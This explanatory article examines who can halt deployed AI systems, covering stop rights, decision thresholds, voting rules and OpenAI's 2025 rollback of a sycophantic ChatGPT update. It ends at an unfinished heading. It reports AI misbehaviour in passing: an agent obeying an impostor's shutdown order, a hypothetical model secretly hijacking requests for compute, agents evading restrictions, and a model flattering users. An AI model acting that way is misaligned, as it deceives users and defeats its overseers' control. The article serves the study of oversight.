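# Who can stop a deployed AI system: authority, incentives and deadlock inside organizations

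## What it means to halt a deployed AI system, and who can order it

A deployed AI system is one in live operation, whether its users are the public, paying customers, or the staff and software agents of the company that built it. The developer is the organization that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work or services, often after buying it from a developer. Halting a system means stopping all or part of it while it is running, either temporarily or permanently. Companies have halted chatbots after they became abusive and test cars after they hit pedestrians.

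Much research on controlling AI examines whether a system would let people switch it off, and some developers now require their models to allow this. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite the code of conduct that Microsoft drafted in September 2026, which forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. They think the rule is right for the models, but it does not settle who is able to shut a system down or who decides to do so, and even a system that fully complies keeps running until someone orders it to stop.

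### Technical ability and authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop it.

Halting a deployed AI system is often technically simpler than it sounds. A language model only produces output. A surrounding program, which holds passwords and account permissions, uses that output to send an email or complete a payment. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that this program is conventional software. Whoever controls it can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez treats agents that look for ways around their restrictions as the most difficult case.

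The authority to stop a system is separate from the ability to stop it. A stop right is a recognized power to order a halt without first getting anyone else's consent. Perez recounts how an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop worked even though the stranger had no right to order it. People can also fail to use a stop that is available to everyone. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in the steps of an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station, and he died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone there could have.

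Perez also tried to measure which half is usually missing. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and Perez resolved their disagreements. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents, and something stopped the system in 241 of those. Private institutions, mostly the companies themselves, made 76 of the stops, government agencies 58, courts 41, and infrastructure providers such as cloud hosts 34. The other 32 came from kill switches built into the system.

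Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was feasible but either the authority to order it (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. Technology was missing more often than authority in cases of physical harm and in those involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Authority was the missing element in 20 percent of the physical harm cases and 14 percent of the agentic ones.

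The count of 506 authority gaps is rough. The two models agreed in only about 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez classed deepfakes and similar content as authority gaps by convention, which raises the count. The category is also broad, since it covers both confusion inside a single company and cases where no court or agency could have compelled a halt. The main pattern held when Perez looked only at the incidents on which both models agreed.

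### Kinds of halt

Switching everything off is the bluntest option. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for developers that borrows from cybersecurity practice, sort the available measures into five kinds:

1. Restrictions on users: the developer disables the account of someone who is using the model to design a pathogen.
2. Limits on frequency: it caps the number of prompts a user can send per hour.
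3. Restrictions on capabilities or features: it filters out any output that looks like malware.
4. Restrictions on uses: it bars customers from building the model into high-stakes applications.
5. Shutdown: it pulls the model from the market, cuts the power to the machines that host it, or destroys it.

Each of these measures is a halt because it stops the system for somebody or for some purpose, though the first four are only partial. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service. It helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and its developer refuses to bring back any older model before checking it for the same tendency. All these measures work only if the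 developer still controls access. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can do little to stop them.

Developers often prefer a partial measure to a full shutdown, which breaks customers' applications, drives some customers to competitors, and in certain industries can lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that few users had come to depend on either. They expect companies to become less willing to shut models down as the models are built into other products.

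In another of their scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users then build agents that run a destabilization campaign against a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. This works because the misuse depended on the higher limit. In another, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters. The developer considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

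### Who may hold a stop right

Six kinds of people or bodies commonly have some claim to order a halt. Companies differ, and the entries below are rough generalizations.

| Who | What they usually know | How fast they can act | What they lose by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Live signals: error rates, logs, complaints; little about contracts or legal exposure | Minutes to hours, day or night | Standing, perhaps the job, if the halt proves needless |
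| Product owner | How customers use the system and what depends on it | Hours | Revenue and launch targets, the measures of the owner's own success |
| Safety or governance team | Test results, risk assessments, outside warnings | Hours to days, often only by persuading someone else | Goodwill among the product teams it works with |
| Executive | A summary from the managers below | Minutes, once reached and convinced | Sales, reputation, ground to competitors |
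| Board | What executives put in its papers | Days to weeks | Good relations with the chief executive, investors' confidence |
| Regulator | Public reports and whatever the company must disclose | Days to years, occasionally hours | A court challenge, blame for the disruption |

The on-call engineer has the most current information and usually the lowest rank. A company can still make use of that position by granting a pre-authorized stop right, which names who may stop the system and what triggers the stop. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with the scenario of the hijacked requests. The trouble starts between one and two in the morning, and an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users. By five, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team lead holds a stop right. The lead consults the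 response plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. Toyota's factories have long had a similar arrangement, the andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish a worker for pulling it.

Safety teams tend to have little power to halt a deployed system. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Adobe's head of AI and data governance writes that ethics officers and governance councils can flag, recommend and escalate, but generally cannot stop anything. The decision usually lies with somebody whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe responded by naming an owner for every AI system and having its steering committee report to the security organization instead of the product team. This is one practitioner's favourable account of their own employer, but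 it is consistent with *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and gave nine of them 25 percent or less for defining who owns a risk.

Boards and regulators have the strongest formal powers but are furthest from the system's operation. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 38 percent of more than 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action against them. Regulators can act quickly when the harm is obvious. The US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence, after two crashes. Perez finds that legal institutions are much weaker against small harms that add up, and against catastrophes that happen too fast for an agency or court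 to build a record.

Many organizations have not settled which of these people decides, or how. In the same poll, ISACA (2026) found that 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28 percent named the board or executives, 18 percent the head of technology, and 13 percent the head of security, while 20 percent did not know. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 percent had a documented shutdown process that their organization tested regularly. Some respondents may not know of a process because they work far from it, though a company would call on people in their professions during an incident.

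Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test than a survey answer. A company should be able to name a person who can stop the system, not just recommend stopping it. It should also be able to give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a figure that outsiders can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested.

### Formal and real authority

The person formally authorized to halt a system may not be the one who actually decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It gives the example of a company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

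Their model explains this by information. A superior and a subordinate must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The superior learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by spending effort. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior who receives a proposal from an informed subordinate accepts it, because a choice of her own might turn out far worse. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

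*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers cases in which an uninformed superior approves an informed subordinate's choice. If the superior is informed 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent, the subordinate's choice prevails this way in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of cases, although the superior could overrule every one.

The same logic applies to a halt. An executive will probably grant an engineer's urgent request for a shutdown, but will probably let the system run if the product owner says the complaints are minor. In the model, when neither party knows anything, they do nothing and nothing happens. With a deployed system, however, the default (what happens if nobody decides in time) is usually that it keeps running.

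Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downward, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. A fast-moving incident can involve all three. They also remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board that first learns of an incident from its quarterly papers is in a similar position. Formal authority can also reduce the flow of information, because a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's may tell her less, for fear that she will use what she learns to overrule him. A product owner who expects the safety committee to pull the product has that reason to withhold information.

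### When the system belongs to a vendor

A deployer may be unable to stop an AI system it bought, even if it has full formal authority over its own business. For example, a bank might use a vendor's model to decide which overdue borrowers to contact, and how. Complaints rise, and the manager responsible wants to turn the model off. Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that the vendor often has the power to detect faults and take the system offline, while the bank answers to regulators. If the contract doesn't give the bank a right to stop the model, naming an owner inside the bank won't create one.

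The bank can stop acting on the model's output if it has staff or simpler rules ready to take over. Duffus and May argue that without such a fallback, management will not use the kill switch. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, so they have an interest in the problem. Their remedies are mostly contract terms, such as prompt notice of incidents, a view into the model and its data, a duty to pass on complaints, and notice of changes to the model. According to a Fintech News Singapore article on a handbook for financial firms, a vendor may retrain a model or alter its safeguards, and a bank without a notice clause learns of the change only when something goes wrong.

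Under guidance that US regulators revised in April 2026, banks remain responsible for the risk of models they buy and must understand and monitor them as far as they can, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit model but not a chatbot bought from a vendor.

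Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control of AI, uses "authoritative corrigibility" to mean that evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to require correction. The bank does not meet this condition when one organization receives complaints and another controls the model. Leaving the vendor may also be impractical, since the customer might have to rewrite applications, move large amounts of data and retrain staff.

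*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues for shifting power to the deployer, because whoever bears the consequences of an action should have the last word on whether it goes ahead. This argument is persuasive for a single loan or customer message, but weaker for a fault in the model itself, which may affect hundreds of customers at once. The vendor is better placed to see such a fault and stop it everywhere.

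### Halting, continuing and restarting

An incident can involve three decisions about stopping an AI system, and different people may make them. The first is the decision to halt, usually made under time pressure and with incomplete evidence.

Continuing to run a system after a warning is also a decision, but people seldom see it as one because nobody has to sign anything to keep the system running. To make such decisions visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each consequential decision and any challenge to it, including the name of anyone who overrides a warning. They would judge the decision by whether that person answered the warning in writing, and would not fault a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

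O'Brien and colleagues say that restarting a system needs its own authorization, with extensive testing and preferably outside reviewers. A team lead who can shut a model down alone should not be able to restart it alone. Urgency justifies letting one person halt a system on thin evidence, but by the time anyone proposes a restart, the urgency has usually passed and the commercial pressure remains. Service contracts often promise customers a minimum uptime, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include exceptions for emergencies, so that a contract does not push them into redeploying a dangerous model.

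## How the costs of stopping and the voting rule delay a halt

Someone with the right to stop an AI system still has to decide whether the evidence justifies stopping it. Waiting usually brings better evidence, but it also allows more harm if the system is dangerous. The length of the delay depends largely on how sure the decision-maker wants to be and how many other people have to agree.

### The stop threshold

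A false stop halts a system that was safe to run. Call its cost *C*: lost revenue, broken services, annoyed customers. Leaving a dangerous system running costs *L*, the loss that a halt would have avoided. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

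*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the stop threshold. If a false stop costs $10 million and a halt would avoid a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1 percent. The decision-maker should therefore halt the system when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 9.1 percent, even if it is probably safe. At a probability of 10 percent, halting is the right policy even though nine out of ten such halts will prove unnecessary.

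Now suppose the company bears the whole cost of a false stop but only a fifth of the loss, because most of the harm falls on users and strangers. For the company, *L* is 20, and the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33 percent. At a probability of 20 percent, halting would cost the company 8 on average and continuing would cost it 4, although the expected loss to everyone from continuing is 20. The company therefore keeps the system running, even if its executives are honest and careful and have estimated the danger correctly.

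The threshold also rises as customers come to depend on the system. If this dependence raises *C* from 10 to 40, the threshold rises to 29 percent for a decision-maker who counts the full loss and to 67 percent for a company that bears a fifth of it. The same evidence can therefore justify withdrawing a chatbot in its first week but not a year later.

Measures that lose less if the system is safe are worth taking at a lower probability of danger. A cap on usage, for example, might lose 2 if the system is safe and prevent 60 of the 100 in losses if it is dangerous. The cap is better than doing nothing once the probability of danger passes 3.2 percent, and a full shutdown is better than the cap only above 16.7 percent. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a graded response of this kind, with a lower threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, than for shutdown.

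### Why AI companies hold back

Most of the reasons O'Brien and colleagues give for companies' reluctance to pull a model amount to a higher *C* or a lower *L*. A company that pulls a model loses customers, loses income during the outage and damages its reputation. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly allow it to do so.

Competition adds to these costs because a less cautious rival can keep a similar model running and take the customers. Suppose 6 of the 10 units in *C* come from customers who switch to a rival. If every company halted at once, each would lose only 4, and the threshold for a company that pays a fifth of the loss would drop from 33 to 17 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to work out a joint response through industry bodies, but they don't specify what it should be.

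Companies may also expect openly available models to reach the same capabilities soon, so that a halt would delay some of the harm rather than prevent it. If half of the loss would happen anyway, the threshold for the same company rises to 50 percent. This argument is sometimes correct, but it is easy to abuse because the company that profits from continuing also estimates how quickly others will catch up.

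Two of the remedies that O'Brien and colleagues suggest would directly change terms in the formula. An insurance pool like the ones shipowners run could lower *C* by covering part of a company's losses when it has to pull a model. Penalties for not promptly pulling a dangerous model would raise the company's share of *L*. They do not estimate how strong any of these pressures is in practice.

### When fear of a false alarm is rational

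Most alarms may be false even when the people raising them are competent. Suppose that 1 in 100 systems under suspicion is dangerous, and that a reviewer calls for a stop in 70 percent of dangerous cases and 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 suspected systems, the reviewer flags 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so a flagged system has only a 12 percent chance of being dangerous. That probability justifies a halt at the 9.1 percent threshold, but not at the company's own threshold of 33 percent.

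If a second reviewer, judging independently, also calls for a stop, the probability of danger rises to 66 percent; if the second reviewer disagrees, it falls to 4 percent. Suppose a dangerous system does 10 units of harm an hour, up to the full 100. Waiting for the second reviewer then leads to a smaller average loss than halting at once, provided the answer arrives within about five hours. After that, the harm done while waiting outweighs the benefit of avoiding false stops.

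False alarms also weaken later warnings. O'Brien and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which operators who receive too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. They add that the volume of data contributes to burnout and high turnover in security teams. An engineer who hesitates to raise a weak alarm may therefore be trying to keep later, stronger alarms credible, or may just want to avoid embarrassment.

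### How many people must agree

Suppose five reviewers judge a system independently, and each calls for a stop with probability 0.7 if it is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe. If the company requires only one call to halt the system, a dangerous system keeps running only when all five reviewers stay silent, which has probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. But the company will also halt a safe system with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent.

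The last column of the table gives the average cost per system reviewed when 10 percent of the systems are dangerous, *C* is 10 and *L* is 100.

| Calls needed to halt | Dangerous systems halted | Safe systems halted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 22.6% | 2.06 |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 2.3% | 0.51 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 83.7% | 0.12% | 1.64 |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 0.003% | 4.72 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 16.8% | below 0.0001% | 8.32 |

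Requiring all five reviewers to agree stops only about one dangerous system in six, even though each reviewer recognizes danger 70 percent of the time. In this example, stopping a system when any two reviewers call for it gives the lowest expected loss. If only 1 percent of the systems were dangerous, false stops would matter more and majority rule would give the lowest expected loss, at 0.17 compared with 0.25 for the two-reviewer rule.

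Economists have studied this trade-off in general terms. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that how an organization arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual errors add up. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) worked out how much agreement a committee should require before it approves a project. Requiring more agreement lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

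The result applies to halts if a warranted halt counts as a good project, worth *L*, and a false stop as a bad one, costing *C*. The line between a good and a bad set of projects is then the stop threshold, where the share of dangerous systems equals *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the share is above that threshold and reviewers are more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, the best rule never requires more than a majority to halt. The example meets both conditions, since the 10 percent share of dangerous systems is above the 9.1 percent threshold and the 30 percent miss rate is above the 5 percent false alarm rate.

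When a request for a halt goes up a chain of command, every level must approve it, as under a unanimity rule. If an engineer, a manager and an executive each have a 70 percent chance of backing a warranted halt, and decide independently, the request succeeds 34 percent of the time. The chance may be higher where the executive has formal authority but in practice follows the engineer's advice. Sah and Stiglitz also note that a chain is the slowest arrangement, since each level waits for the one below.

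Discussion also delays committees. If each of the five members needs ten minutes to explain a view, a joint meeting takes 50 minutes, while a full round of one-to-one conversations takes 200.

All these figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which colleagues seldom do. They read the same dashboard, trust the same tests and answer to the same boss. If all five always reached the same conclusion, every rule would perform like a single reviewer, halting 70 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones. If they shared one judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, the one-call rule would miss 15 percent of dangerous systems instead of 0.24 percent. A majority would catch 77 percent, and unanimity would catch 43 percent. Correlation makes unanimity easier to reach but removes much of the protection a large panel provides, so adding one outside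 reviewer with different data may help more than adding several colleagues.

### The case against lone stop rights

Under the one-call rule, any reviewer can stop a system alone, so false stops become more common as the number of reviewers grows. A group of ten reviewers would halt 40 percent of safe systems, and a group of twenty would halt 64 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people who all want the common good can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is −1, so that nobody should act, a single person acts about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent. No individual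 is biased, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several tends to be too high.

People can correct for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before acting when many others could also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the action is as likely to be good as bad, the best cutoff for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. A reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, emphasizes this correction and objects to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action in general. The correction would be hard for an engineer to make at two in the morning, because it requires knowing how many colleagues have the same right to act and how reliable they are.

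A simpler solution is to give the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues use the deliberately silly example of letting the tallest member of the group decide. This rule removes the excess action but leaves the group exposed to that person's mistakes. In the earlier example, a single reviewer's average cost is 3.45, which is worse than a majority vote's, but one reviewer can decide without a meeting.

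The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to halts than to many other actions. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it is milder when an action can be undone, and a company can usually restart a system it stopped by mistake. The same reasoning counts against vetoes. If any one person can block a halt, the most optimistic member of the group decides, which is why unanimity performs so badly in the table.

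Bostrom and colleagues concede that, historically, people who acted alone have often done good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the curse may have helped by offsetting other pressures against acting alone. By that logic, letting one person stop a system is most useful where staff are already too reluctant to stop things.

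### Evidence that people are too slow to act

One reason people are reluctant to act is that others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let participants overhear what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Participants who thought more bystanders were present felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the emergency. *Bystander Apathy*, a textbook account, gives the response rates as 85 percent for participants who thought they were alone with the victim and 31 percent for those who thought they were in a group of six.

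These numbers weaken the case for the one-call rule. If five bystanders each had a 31 percent chance of responding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would respond is 84 percent, about the same as for a single bystander. Giving more people the authority to act can therefore fail to raise the chance that anyone does, if each person becomes less likely to act.

Unlike Darley and Latané's participants, engineers at a company can check whether a colleague has already responded, and some are assigned to respond because they are on call. The experiment is therefore most relevant to an alert that reaches dozens of people and names none of them. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) describes a similar problem in business projects: when responsibilities are unclear, managers can miss signs of trouble because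 each assumes that somebody else is dealing with them.

People who know that the decision is theirs face a different problem, escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. In a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of a company. After bad results, students who had made the original choice put more into the failing part than students who had inherited it. Escalation seems to be common in software. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* puts the share of information technology projects affected at 30 to 40 percent.

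Sarens and Nuijten describe two habits of thought behind escalation of commitment: people feel that they have invested too much to quit, or that they are too close to finishing. The second matters less for a deployed system, which is already complete. Personal responsibility is more relevant, since the executive who approved a launch often has to decide whether to halt the system. Still, a company that keeps a profitable system running is not necessarily escalating, because *C* legitimately includes future revenue, though not money already spent.

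The closest evidence concerns the "deaf effect", researchers' term for managers receiving a clear warning and carrying on. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems and must either launch the system or hold it back for more testing. Participants were more willing to change course when they thought the report was relevant. Its perceived relevance depended on the reporter's credibility, whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job, and how risky the project seemed.

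An earlier experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), also found that credibility mattered. According to Sarens and Nuijten, it varied credibility partly by describing the auditor as someone who tended to cry wolf. That reputation made a warning easier to dismiss, which supports the worry about false alarms. The reporter's gender also affected the response, although it has no bearing on whether a warning is sound.

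In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016, *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*) found that decision-makers took a warning more seriously when they saw the messenger as a partner. This effect was weaker when the choice was presented in terms of losses, which is how a halt usually looks to the person who has to order it. In the *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* experiment, participants were less likely to ignore a warning that told them what their peers do, especially if it came from a partner.

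Later studies support parts of this account. Sarens and Nuijten report that one experiment partly confirmed the influence of the reporter's role, and that a replication in the United States, Germany and China partly confirmed the expected effects of culture. Cuellar's *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) adds that decision-makers are more likely to ignore bad news if they overestimate their control over the outcome or see the setting as highly political. Sarens and Nuijten also collected eleven real cases from internal auditors. Because the auditors chose which cases to describe, the collection shows that the deaf effect happens outside the laboratory but can't show how often.

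The experiments are better evidence of what makes people ignore warnings than of how often they would ignore one in a real incident. Role-players lose nothing by delaying a launch, whereas an executive who halts a live system takes it away from people already using it and so probably faces stronger pressure to continue.

### How the default settles a deadlock

Reviewers may split evenly, abstain or be asleep, and the default then determines whether the system keeps running. Suppose that five reviewers with the same error rates as before must agree unanimously to override the default. If the system runs unless all five vote to halt it, they stop 16.8 percent of dangerous systems. If it stops unless all five vote to keep it running, they stop 99.8 percent of dangerous systems but also 22.6 percent of safe ones. The reviewers, the evidence and the unanimity rule are the same in both cases, so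 the difference comes from the default.

A tied vote is also evidence of danger, because such reviewers rarely raise false alarms. With four of them, a two-to-two vote is about twenty times as likely when the system is dangerous as when it is safe. If 10 percent of the systems they review are dangerous, a tie raises the probability of danger to 68 percent. The four reviewers halt 65 percent of dangerous systems if a tie lets the system keep running, and 92 percent if a tie stops it. Stopping on a tie also raises the share of safe systems halted from 0.05 to 1.4 percent.

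Stopping is the wrong default when a sudden halt could kill people, as it might if an emergency service relied on the system and had no replacement. *C* may then be as large as *L*, and a partial halt can be a better default. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the hijacked requests, the automatic limit takes effect once customers mark more than 3 percent of responses as unsatisfactory. It spares essential users, and the staff investigate afterwards.

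A company can also attach a deadline to the default. For example, a system might keep running for an hour after a serious alert and then stop unless a named person signs an order to continue. The hour leaves time for a second opinion, and anyone who wants to keep the system running after that has to act.

Drug trials already make stopping easier than restarting. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Covid-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but restarting it required an investigation and a review by regulators. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials.

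## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. The company withdrew the update within days. The fault is called sycophancy, which means seeking users' approval at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to stop the update, so any delay came from inside the company.

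### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. On Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He conceded almost immediately that the model "glazes too much" (flatters excessively) and promised a fix, The Decoder reported on April 26 in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

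Users started complaining right away. Some baited the model for fun, and one got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a more worrying example, a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This fix was quick but partial. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, suggested that instructions cannot undo a tendency that training has built into a model's weights.

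The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the earlier version back first. By late Tuesday everyone had it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. The first fix came about three days after OpenAI began releasing the update, and the last users were off it after about five. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

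### Why OpenAI launched the update

The update had passed most of its tests. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions before release, and A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

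Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, dissented after trying each candidate by hand in what the company calls a vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to them because it prolonged the conversation and praised the user too readily.

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI says some expert testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the warning harder to dismiss as a vague feeling.

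No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. The omission is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behavior clearly contradicted the Spec. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

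OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Asking whether to withhold the update made launching the default and put the burden of proof on the testers who had doubts.

The evidence in favor of launching was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. But its A/B tests also relied partly on these ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and flattery will look like an improvement in tests based on those ratings. The A/B tests were therefore a poor check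 on sycophancy, and the vibe check was the only test likely to catch it. In a commentary on the postmortem, the programmer Willison (2025) says he thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe check.

The Model Behavior team could object to the launch but apparently had no power to block it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as hallucination and deception served more to track progress.

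It is still unclear who approved the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name the person, but they report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update and that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's postmortem says only that "we" decided, and does not mention any role for the company's safety committees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, listed the approver's identity as an open question in July 2025. The answer may still emerge, because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

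### Why the rollback was fast but incomplete

Once OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, it faced few obstacles. The previous version, released in late March and known internally as GG, was still available and had already been in public use, so nobody had to build a replacement. OpenAI controlled the servers and could switch everyone over without asking users to install anything. Anyone could check the public criticism by typing a question. OpenAI's most vocal users were mocking the update, so keeping it would have hurt the company's reputation more than admitting a mistake.

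GG was also sycophantic. When Altman admitted the problem that Sunday, he was referring to the last couple of updates, including GG. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and this one removed only the worst of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

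The harm from milder sycophancy was also harder to see. A screenshot could capture HH's absurd compliments, but not a delusion that built up over weeks of private conversation. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI withdrew HH in days, but did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

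The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of the cases. They are better evidence against the slower decision to leave a sycophantic model in place than against the launch of HH, which drew more attention.

### What OpenAI promised

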